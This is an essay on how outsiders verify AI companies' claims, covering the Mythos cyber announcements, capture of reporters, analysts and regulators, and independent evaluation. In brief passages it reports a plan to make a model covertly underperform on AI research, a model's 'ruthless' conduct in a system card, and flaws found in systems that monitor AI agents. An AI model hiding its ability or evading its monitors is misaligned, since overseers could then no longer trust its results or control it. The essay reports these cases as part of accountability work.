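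Anthropic couldn't publish most of its evidence without helping attackers. It described a few flaws that programmers had already fixed, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. For some others, it published a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. When Anthropic later reveals the document, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the company had written exactly those words by April. A hash can't prove that the flaw is real, but it stops a company from improving its claim afterwards. Companies could also use hashes for many other results they aren't ready to publish.

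Without waiting for the documents, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large American banks that same week to discuss the risk.

Critics thought Anthropic had shown too little. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company had left out details needed to judge its claims, such as how often the model reported flaws that weren't real and how it compared with existing tools. Jamieson O'Reilly, who breaks into organisations' systems with their permission, argued that attackers rarely need previously unknown flaws, so a large stock of them matters less than it seems. Gary Marcus, who had dismissed hopes of an AI solution to a famous maths problem, called the announcement overblown, partly because smaller models could find some of the same flaws.

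The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with access to Mythos, tested it in April. Mythos became the first model to take over the institute's small simulated company network. That network was weakly defended, so the test couldn't show that Mythos would succeed against a well-run bank. By December, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened network in every completed run, though again nobody was actively defending it.

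In July, Anthropic reported that researchers using Mythos had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use. Cryptographers can check a published attack without access to the model, so these results are much better evidence of its ability than a count of secret flaws.

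Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported in November on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, only about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

Khlaaf's criticism has held up best, because even the ledger doesn't show how often the AI raises false alarms. A fix is good evidence that a flaw was real, but an unfixed report may be wrong, trivial or not yet dealt with. Khlaaf was asking for evidence, though, and didn't imply that the model was weak.

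The institute tested whether Mythos could carry out a whole break-in, and it could. So although O'Reilly was right that a count of unknown flaws is a poor measure of danger, it would have been a mistake to conclude that Mythos was not very dangerous.

Marcus's overall verdict looks wrong after those tests. His point about smaller models was a fair objection to treating Mythos as unique, but it was a bad reason to worry less, because if cheaper models could find some of the same flaws, more people could use them in attacks.

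It is harder to say whether Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos. The ledger supports the decision in one way, because thousands of reported flaws remained unfixed and attackers could still have found them. It also suggests that the head start helped defenders less than Anthropic had hoped, because finding flaws turned out to be much faster than fixing them.

### When an official should act and a reporter should not assert

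In April, only a small group could know how much of the Mythos announcement was true. Reporters had good reason not to state Anthropic's claims as fact, though Bessent and Powell were still justified in calling in the banks.

Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being true. If it is true and nobody prepares, the loss will be 10 units. A precaution costs 1 unit and prevents the whole loss. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10, or 3 units, so the official should pay for the precaution. In general, the official should act if

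chance that the claim is true > cost of precaution ÷ loss it prevents

which here means a chance above 10%. If the precaution stops only half the loss, the threshold rises to 20%, and the official should still act. If it stops only a quarter, the threshold is 40%, and the official should look for something better.

A reporter can easily say who made a claim instead of stating it as fact. Suppose stating a false claim as fact does 19 times as much harm as merely attributing a true one. The reporter should then state the claim as fact only if the chance that it is true is above 95%, the point at which the expected harms are equal (0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19). If the chance is 30%, the reporter should attribute the claim, even though the official is right to act on it.

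An official who follows this rule will often prepare for things that don't happen. Preparing for ten such claims would cost 10 units. About seven of the claims would turn out to be false, but preparing for the other three would save 30 units. A false alarm therefore doesn't prove that the official was gullible.

Waiting for a test is sometimes better. Suppose a reliable test will settle the 30% claim in a week. Acting now means a loss of 1, and a threat that strikes before the official acts means a loss of 10. If q is the chance that a real threat strikes during that week, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × (10q + (1 − q)), or 0.3 + 2.7q. Waiting is better if q is below about 26%. An official who expects a test within days can therefore postpone an expensive precaution but should take the easy ones immediately, such as calling a meeting and asking banks how quickly they can install security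 updates. Those updates would be useful even if Anthropic had exaggerated.

Companies can also easily exploit a low threshold. If a government will act on a 10% chance that a claim is true, a frightening announcement can lead it to act even when the claim is probably false. Officials should be especially careful with precautions that benefit the company making the claim, such as buying its product or restricting its competitors. These require stronger evidence because they usually harm the public more than they seem to.

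### Wording, and when to return to the story

Reporters can easily mistake an official's precaution for confirmation. In the example, the official's decision shows only that they put the chance above 10%. It is evidence for the claim only if the official had seen something the public had not. A reporter could accurately write "regulators met banks after Anthropic's warning", but could write "regulators confirmed the danger" only if an official had tested the model or seen the flaws.

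In coverage of the enzyme system, a few words determined whether a claim appeared as Anthropic's or as fact. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026), attributes the claim to Anthropic and says that Claude "helped", which remains accurate however the dispute ends. Bassi's headline, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026), also attributes the claim. But the summary beneath it says in the magazine's own voice that the work is a major advance because the AI made the discovery "mostly on its own", which was the part outsiders could least check.

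| What outsiders know | Wording that fits |
|---|---|
| Only that the company made the claim | "Anthropic says its model found thousands of serious flaws. It has published details of a few." |
| The result is right, but only the company knows how the AI got it | "The seeds came from a clock. Anthropic says Claude worked this out in under half an hour." |
| A computer has checked the proof, but experts have not checked the statement | "A computer has checked the proof. Experts are still checking that it proves what OpenAI announced." |
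| Somebody disputes who was first | "Anthropic says the finding is new. A Copenhagen team says it already knew of it but had not published." |
| Officials are taking precautions | "Officials are preparing in case the claim is true. They have not said that they verified it." |

Reporters need to choose their verbs with the same care throughout a story. A reporter who writes in the first paragraph that a company "says" its model made a discovery, then refers in the fifth to "the model's discovery", has dropped the attribution without any new evidence.

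A story about an untested claim should also name the event that would settle it, so that readers and the reporter's editor know when to expect more. For a computer-checked proof, that event is the experts' report on what the theorem means. For the enzyme system, it is an experiment showing what the system does or an outside review of the logs. Reporters had good reason to return to Mythos in April, when a government tester had results, in July, when cryptographers had something to check, and in November, when the count of fixes was available. The next occasion will be when Anthropic reveals the documents behind its hashes.

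If no such event has happened after three months, the reporter should ask the company for an update on the claim and publish the answer, even if nothing has changed. Companies have little reason to announce that a result didn't hold up, so without this follow-up, failures will go unreported more often than successes.

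## How journalists, analysts, evaluators and officials become captured

Capture happens when people meant to scrutinise an industry come to serve its interests or adopt its point of view, often without noticing. Journalists, analysts, evaluators and officials can become captured because they depend on the AI companies they judge for information, income or future jobs. For example, a reporter who asks a company whether last spring's discovery held up will probably need the same company's help with next month's story.

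### Ties are not proof

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues set two conditions for regulatory capture. A policy must go against the public interest, and it must result from industry influence on the people who made it. It isn't capture if a company persuades an official to adopt a rule that serves the public, or if it benefits from a mistake the official made without its influence. The same test works for journalists and evaluators, who are captured when a company's influence leads them to publish articles or results that mislead the public in its favour.

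Capture is hard to prove because nobody can observe what the same person would have written or decided without ties to a company. Researchers can approximate this by comparing people before and after a rule changed, or similar people with and without such ties. A list of payments and meetings shows only that someone had a reason to treat the company leniently.

| Mechanism | How it works | What would show it | What guards against it |
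|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing access | A company tells its critics less than its supporters | Critics soften their work to get information back | Equal disclosure; sources the company doesn't control |
| Money | People avoid harming whoever pays them, or funders pick people who already agree | Work changes when payments start or stop, but similar unpaid work doesn't | Published funders, several of them; a firm right to publish |
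| Movement of staff | Officials go easy on a possible employer, or trust former colleagues too much | Officials who later joined a company had treated it better than their colleagues did | Waiting periods; disclosure of job talks |
| Cheap ready-made information | Using a company's material is quicker than finding one's own | Stories repeat the company's claims when better evidence was available | Time for original work; follow-up stories |
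| Lack of expertise | People who can't judge a claim defer to the company's experts | They accept an argument that independent experts could have refuted | Technical staff; outside experts with no stake |

### What criticism costs a financial analyst

The best evidence about access comes from stock analysts, who publish earnings forecasts and recommendations to buy or sell a company's shares. Researchers can later check these forecasts against actual earnings. If managers share more information with analysts who recommend buying the company's shares, those analysts' forecasts should improve relative to other analysts' forecasts.

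Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, found that company managers gave more information to stock analysts who rated their companies favourably. They analysed roughly 20,000 recommendations from 1993 to 2002, and the evidence was strongest before a new rule restricted private disclosure, according to the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006). They had to infer what managers disclosed from the accuracy of the analysts' forecasts. Studying a company closely might also make an analyst both more enthusiastic and more accurate, but that wouldn't explain why the pattern was stronger before the rule. Managers therefore probably did reward favourable analysts, though the study doesn't show that analysts raised their ratings to earn the reward.

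Regulation Fair Disclosure, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission passed in October 2000, required companies to give important information to all investors at the same time. Analysts warned that their forecasts would get worse without private access, but Kellogg Insight's *Savvy Financial Analysts Have Adapted to Regulation Fair Disclosure* reports research showing that accuracy did not fall.

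Private contact still had some value. A survey of more than 700 US analysts, described in IR Impact's *Inside the black box of analyst decision making* (2014), suggested that managers were still privately giving some of them useful information. The rule lets a manager share a detail that is unimportant by itself, even if it completes a picture the analyst has pieced together from other sources. *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (Markov and Subasi, 2014) found that changes in an analyst's recommendation moved share prices more if the analyst's firm hosted investor conferences with the company.

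Enforcement seems to have mattered too. In 2005 the SEC lost its first court case under the rule, against Siebel Systems. *Managers’ Private Communications with Analysts* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2025) finds that analysts' reports became more informative after the ruling, which suggests that managers had gone back to telling some analysts more than others.

A fair-disclosure rule can therefore reduce the reward for being agreeable, at least while companies expect the regulator to enforce it. But this rule protects investors, so it doesn't stop an AI company from choosing which reporter gets an exclusive or which developers try a model early.

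Analysts can also look for information that managers don't control. Klein, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Seeking Out Non-Public Information*, studied healthcare analysts who used freedom of information law to get FDA records of factory inspections, complaints and drug applications. In the year after they received the records, the shares they recommended buying did better and those they recommended selling did worse. People who follow AI could make similar requests to public agencies that buy or test models, although the agencies may withhold trade secrets.

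Financial journalists describe pressure like that on analysts. *Meet the Press*, a survey of 462 of them, found that they relied heavily on private conversations with managers and often faced a backlash after unfavourable articles. The backlash is usually mild. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, 53% thought a negative article was very likely to bring a call from the company's media office, while 22% thought they were very likely to lose access to managers. Some companies have gone further, according to Nieman Reports' *Corporations Work Hard to Prevent Reporting*, by keeping critical reporters out of annual meetings and leaking their stories to competitors.

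The FDA's embargoes show that the pressure can change what reporters do. One reporter accepted a ban on outside comment despite objecting to it, and another apologised for telling readers about it. AI reporters have similar reasons to be careful, because a few companies hold most of the information they want. Any claim that this has softened their stories is still an inference. If a company cut off a critical reporter, that would be evidence of pressure, but not of capture unless the reporting changed as a result.

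### Who supplies the news about AI

A newsroom can end up following AI companies' timetable even if no company threatens or pays it. A launch gives reporters a date, charts, quotations and sometimes an executive to interview, while testing the model independently takes days and may require a specialist. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, journalism professor Marisa Porto says reporters seldom return to ask whether a product worked or people adopted it, because "the system rewards what's new to the marketplace".

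Two studies give an idea of how much AI news starts with the industry. Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. According to Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, this 2018 study found that nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. People and organisations from industry made up 33% of the distinct sources. Academics made up about 17%, according to Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*

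The second study, Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers The New York Times from January to March 2024. It found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology, and only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. The newspaper called industry insiders "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". Barakat doesn't report how many stories the sample contained, so it is hard to know how precise the percentages are.

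These figures show that reporters depend on industry sources, but not that they are captured. A reporter covering a company's product should normally quote the company, and nobody has established what the right percentage would be. The figures also don't show whether reporters checked what they heard. Nielsen thinks they often didn't, and says research on AI coverage generally finds it positive and even uncritical. In one review of 30 studies, most found largely positive evaluations of AI.

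Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examine the effect of sources more directly by comparing 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022. For each article, they recorded whether it cited people invested in the AI product under discussion, such as its developers and sellers, and whether it put more emphasis on benefits or costs.

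| People cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The sources may not have caused all of the difference between 71% and 12%, because a story's subject can affect both its sources and its tone. A reporter writing about a promising medical tool will naturally call its makers, while one writing about police surveillance may call lawyers and campaigners.

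Some reporters were also critical without citing a critical source. Of the New York Times articles that cited only invested people, 38% still emphasised costs, usually because the journalist added their own criticism. In The Wall Street Journal, only 7% did. So a story with one-sided sources can still be balanced if the reporter knows enough to disagree.

### How critical coverage can still depend on companies

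Many people in the technology industry think the press is relentlessly hostile, and some studies partly support them. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to judge the tone of 8,924 articles about AI, published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. In North America, 33.1% of the articles were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions.

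This seems to be mainly because North American news is negative in general. The researchers also checked 4,000 articles about other subjects and found that 40.8% of the North American ones were negative, so AI coverage was less negative than other news. North American stories were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary message about AI, but the gap fell to 5.0 points after the researchers adjusted for general tone.

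Reporters can be critical in their coverage and still depend on company sources for their facts. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 167 of the 208 articles (80%) cited at least one person invested in the product. Yet half of The Washington Post's articles were mainly about costs, while 29% were mainly about benefits.

Companies can themselves supply the facts for alarming stories about their products. Axios took its account of Claude Mythos Preview's ruthless behaviour as a business executive from Anthropic's own system card, and the "robot apocalypse" headlines about GPT-2 followed an email from OpenAI. These negative stories also advertise how powerful the product is.

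A reporter can also dislike a company's plans while accepting its view of the future. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, rather than simply hyping it. João Magalhães, one of the researchers, says that this served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who wanted to resist the technology. The assumption that AI's impact was unavoidable has held up fairly well as a prediction, since more than a billion people now use AI.

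Negative coverage isn't necessarily well informed either. Vicsek and colleagues found that disappointment with AI was more common than hype in the articles they studied, and over half the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings. Some told readers to lower their expectations. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, five months after the sample ended, and would have badly surprised readers who had taken the negative articles as a forecast.

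A fact that the company would not have volunteered, such as a failed test or an unhappy customer, is better evidence of a story's independence than the story's tone. A favourable story that includes the reporter's own tests is more independent than an angry one based entirely on a system card.

### Money from AI companies

News publishers increasingly do business with the companies they cover. Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025) reports that several dozen publishers had agreed to license their content to OpenAI or share revenue with Perplexity, an AI search company. The researchers interviewed 34 people, mostly from news organisations. Some thought the deals could be "free money", while others called this "a really scary moment for journalism".

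Publishers have reason to worry about depending on such income. In 2020 Google promised news publishers $1 billion over three years, and Facebook promised the same amount a few months later. By 2022 Facebook was declining to renew its licensing agreements, and in 2023 Google made large cuts to its news division. A publisher that has hired staff with an AI company's money may hesitate to upset the company when the contract is due for renewal.

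The interviews show that publishers are aware of the risk, but they don't show that the deals have changed coverage. To test that, researchers could compare how coverage of OpenAI changed after publishers signed deals with how it changed over the same period at publishers without one. They would also have to account for financial interests on the other side, such as those of The New York Times's owners, since the paper sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright in 2023.

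Evidence from before the AI boom is mixed. In a survey from 2000, Pew Research Center found that 32% of local reporters and 15% of national ones admitted to softening a story to protect their news organisation's interests. Talking Biz News' *Harvard prof* (2007) describes a study by Gregory Miller, who examined press coverage of companies that had misbehaved and found no evidence that advertising revenue influenced it. These results could both be right, because editors may protect an advertiser from a mildly critical article but still publish a major fraud story, which every competitor would want. If AI money works the same way, its effect will be easier to find in routine product coverage than in coverage of scandals.

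Publishers can reduce the risk by keeping the people who negotiate licences away from editors, and by disclosing a deal in every article about the company. Disclosure lets readers look for the effects of the conflict of interest, though it doesn't remove the conflict.

### Money from their critics

In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter. The reporter had a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career journalists to work in newsrooms for several months. Some of Tarbell's money came from the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI risks and was mentioned in the story. NBC then added a disclosure.

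Tarbell said it had a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work, and never directed coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at several newsrooms said fellows answered to the newsrooms' editors. Tani wrote that fellows had produced real scoops, including positive stories about AI and critical ones about both Anthropic and OpenAI. But he thought editors should hesitate before accepting journalists whose funder had a position on the subject they covered.

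OpenAI had a good argument about disclosure, since the story mentioned one of Tarbell's funders and readers needed to know about the funding. Its argument against the story itself was much weaker, because it did not claim that the reporting was wrong. The funding alone gave readers no reason to doubt the story's reporting on the legal threats.

The firewall also leaves funders one way to influence coverage. Those who worry about AI can pay for more reporters to cover it without directing any stories. Readers will then see more investigations of AI companies, even if each one is accurate and the editors make every decision. This is a form of filtered evidence, because the money can change what the public hears without changing what any reporter thinks. The same thing happens when companies fund academics who already agree with them, a practice that a former congressional staffer described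 to Wei and colleagues.

More ties of this kind are easy to find. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also supports Tarbell and has ties to Anthropic. Its director of communications was once executive editor of Time, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows. Semafor, which published Tani's article, briefly had one too. An expert on media ethics declined to comment to Tani because of ties to one of the organisations involved. None of this shows that anyone slanted a story, and a reader who rejected every source with such ties would have few well-informed sources left.

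### Who pays Epoch AI

Evaluators need money too, and most of the people who want to pay them care about the results. Epoch AI's *Funders* is unusually open about where the research group's money comes from. Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient's grants since June 2022 total about $47.8 million, or roughly 96% of the donations for which Epoch lists an amount. The list leaves out donations below $70,000 and doesn't show how much Epoch earns from contracts.

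Epoch also works for the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and in 2026 Epoch audited the benchmark's data for the company. Epoch has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and in 2024 it ran a small pilot project for Anthropic. It also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so it would benefit if AI companies did well.

A funder worried about AI risk and a company with a new model to sell might both welcome evidence that AI is advancing quickly, but the company would not welcome evidence that its own model was worse than it had said. Epoch says it cares deeply about editorial independence and considers whether it will have full control over the published results before accepting a project. It also promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements.

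Epoch's record suggests that money has influenced its disclosures more than its scores. It kept OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath secret for a time, as its contract required. But it published a score for o3 far below OpenAI's own, and it later rated OpenAI's latest model well below Anthropic's on real work. An evaluator captured by OpenAI would probably have delayed or softened both results.

Influence from Epoch's main donor is harder to rule out, because it could affect which questions Epoch studies even if every answer is correct. Several large donors with different views would be a better safeguard than a promise from one. Letting outsiders rerun the tests would also be better, since whether a result is correct doesn't depend on the motives of whoever paid for it. Evaluators who work inside AI companies also depend on those companies for access.

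### How companies influence officials

Government officials have to regulate technology that the companies usually understand better than they do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that capture is more likely when innovation is rapid, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. All of this is true of frontier AI.

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts who did not work for companies developing general-purpose AI. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence. Companies can set the agenda by, for example, persuading officials that regulation would help China win an AI race, or by proposing standards that officials then take as a starting point. Experts mentioned lobbying and similar advocacy in 13 interviews, influence on academics in 10, and companies' control over information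 in 9.

A former congressional staffer said that companies like to have arguments "in the technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An official in that position may concede without being persuaded. The experts interviewed mostly worried that AI rules would be too weak or would never be passed. Only three interviews covered companies using regulation against competitors, which is what most people in the public debate mean by capture.

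Most of the experts did not think US AI policy had already been captured. They also suggested 14 goals for regulation, from preventing harm to encouraging innovation. This makes capture hard to establish, because people who disagree about what the public interest requires will also disagree about whether a policy harms it.

Some of the most vivid examples involve people who moved from government to companies. According to Wei and colleagues, Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped it. In the United States, the top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer went to work for Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. These cases show that former officials can be useful to companies, but not that serving officials made worse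 decisions because they hoped for a job. The experts disagreed about how much this problem had mattered in AI so far. A waiting period before officials can join companies they have regulated would reduce the temptation, but it might also discourage the technical experts governments need to hire.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports 249 instances of apparent capture in 100 news articles on AI regulation. They involve 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, hype, private meetings and disregard for existing laws. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Many of the mechanisms are attempts at influence, and the articles may not show whether those attempts worked.

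The total also depends heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles drawn from an expert-compiled collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. Two people labelled each article independently, and for 35 of the 100 articles they had no mechanism in common before they discussed it. The study is a useful catalogue of what to look for, but the 249 instances do not show that 249 decisions were captured.

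### Do companies bury regulators in paper?

One theory of capture is that companies overwhelm regulators with so much technical material that nobody else can keep up. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this using 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to find and classify the sources that each comment cited.

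Businesses cited less than most other organisations. In comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups included more than twice as many citations as businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Businesses were also no more likely than other groups to cite their own work, after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to capture. This fits Wei and colleagues' interviews, in which only one expert mentioned companies overloading officials with information.

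Citations are an imperfect measure, though. A company can describe its own data without citing anything, and a regulator may find that more useful than 20 academic papers. Trade associations also speak for businesses, and they cited legal sources about three times as often as the companies did. Above all, public comments are only the channel everyone can see. In 2023, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry, according to an expert Wei and colleagues interviewed. Researchers can count those meetings but can't read what companies said in them.

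Officials can't avoid the companies, because the companies often have the best information. If an official drops a proposed rule after a briefing, the company may have captured the official or may have pointed out a mistake in the rule. The official can find out by asking a technical expert with no stake in the outcome what the company's argument leaves out. Governments that employ such experts can do this before every important decision. Wei and colleagues also recommend more technical expertise in civil society and independent funding for AI research, so that officials have someone else to ask.

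## Setting up independent verification, and what it would change

Independent verification is a check by people the company doesn't control and whose pay doesn't depend on the result. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Terms like these heavily affect what outsiders learn from an evaluation.

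### Who picks the evaluator, and who pays

AI companies currently pick their own evaluators. This has some advantages, because few organisations have the skills and the company has to trust the evaluator with its secrets. But a company can choose a lenient evaluator, or stop inviting a harsh one. A government agency could choose instead, if it had enough expertise to tell good evaluators from bad ones.

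Companies could also test each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies came close to agreeing to do this. A rival has the expertise and little reason to be lenient. But a rival also benefits if its competitor looks bad, and two companies with the same weakness might both prefer not to mention it.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity. They are also business partners. In December 2025, they announced a joint group to sell AI services based on Claude and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Accenture could therefore lose much more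 than its evaluation fee by publishing a harsh report.

METR relies on donations, and its *Updates* page lists commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. Its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 was unpaid, according to METR (2026). Anthropic therefore has little power over METR's income, but it can still end METR's access.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

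METR could address the social ties by keeping staff with conflicts of interest off the relevant assessments. It has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, which is some evidence against capture. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator that Anthropic can dismiss is a much weaker check than a bank supervisor.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these choices matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Large factories there had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

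Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. They randomly placed 233 of 473 factories under new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff then repeated the measurements at some factories without warning the auditors. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

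Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors had missed 88% of the violators. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit.

The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so replacing dishonest people can't explain the whole result.

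The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how well each would have worked alone. But the logic of repeat checks is simple. An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly if

chance of a repeat check × loss if caught > gain from a false report

If staff recheck one report in five and always notice a false one, the loss has to be more than five times the gain.

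The factory pollution experiment is an imperfect guide for AI. Gujarat had a legal limit, an agreed way to measure dust, hundreds of similar factories and a regulator that could close them. There is no agreed unit for the danger of an AI model, and only a few organisations can assess one, so assigning evaluators at random might send a biology specialist to judge a cyber risk. AI evaluators also have public reputations to protect, and there is no evidence that they invent results as Gujarat's auditors did.

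Repeat checks should carry over to AI evaluation better than random assignment. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests, even if the company had picked both evaluators. Central payment should also carry over, since several companies could contribute to a pool that pays evaluators regardless of what they find.

### How much access

Anyone can test a public model without being chosen by the company, but they may not know whether the company has limited its performance. Anthropic originally planned to make Claude Fable 5 perform worse on frontier AI development in ways users couldn't see, according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. An outsider measuring the model's ability to do AI research could have underestimated it without noticing a problem. Anthropic changed the plan after criticism.

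Evaluators with access before release can find problems while the company still has time to fix them, but their access may be quite limited. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days to test the model and could read its reasoning. METR mostly relied on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. An evaluator in this position can find contradictions in what the company provides but may not notice omissions.

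Governments can also lose this access. In 2025, Anthropic let UK government researchers test systems at several stages of development and changed its safeguards in response to their findings, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described a second refusal by Anthropic and reports that OpenAI would also withhold a model.

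On 3 December a British minister said the UK AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament's *USA* (2026)). He didn't say which models, so his answer is compatible with the September refusals. The institute has the technical skills and doesn't need the companies' money, but it still needs their permission to test models before deployment.

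Access to internal models, records and staff is much more informative because outsiders know least about what companies haven't released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' full written reasoning, along with information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than before each launch, which suits risks from models that never go on sale.

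Deeper access has already revealed problems that outsiders could not have found by testing public models. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar result at OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### What evaluators should test

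Evaluators can rerun benchmarks, look for dangers the company may have missed, or check the company's own statements. Apollo Research has proposed that evaluators check a company's claims one by one.

Apollo's approach would produce results that outsiders can use. An evaluator could report, for example, whether Anthropic's models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and how much people helped. The evaluator might find that the records support the claim, contradict it or don't settle it. A reporter could quote that finding directly, whereas a general statement that an evaluator "worked with" the company doesn't verify any particular claim.

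If evaluators only check what a company claims, the company could avoid an awkward check by making vaguer claims or by not mentioning a danger at all. Evaluators should therefore also ask every company a fixed list of questions, such as how much better its best internal model is than its best public one.

A narrow list can make an audit almost useless. A 2021 New York City law requires bias audits of some automated hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites it as a warning, because the law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change much. Employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers their software. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law rather than exempt from it.

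A broad list creates a different problem because nobody knows how to test for some of the most important risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Huo's NPR report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) raises similar doubts about the science. Evaluators should distinguish the facts they have checked from their opinions about risk.

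### Who can edit or delay the report

Companies have had very different powers over METR's reports. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary about Mythos 5.1, though METR approved the final text. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR needed companies' approval to include non-public facts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

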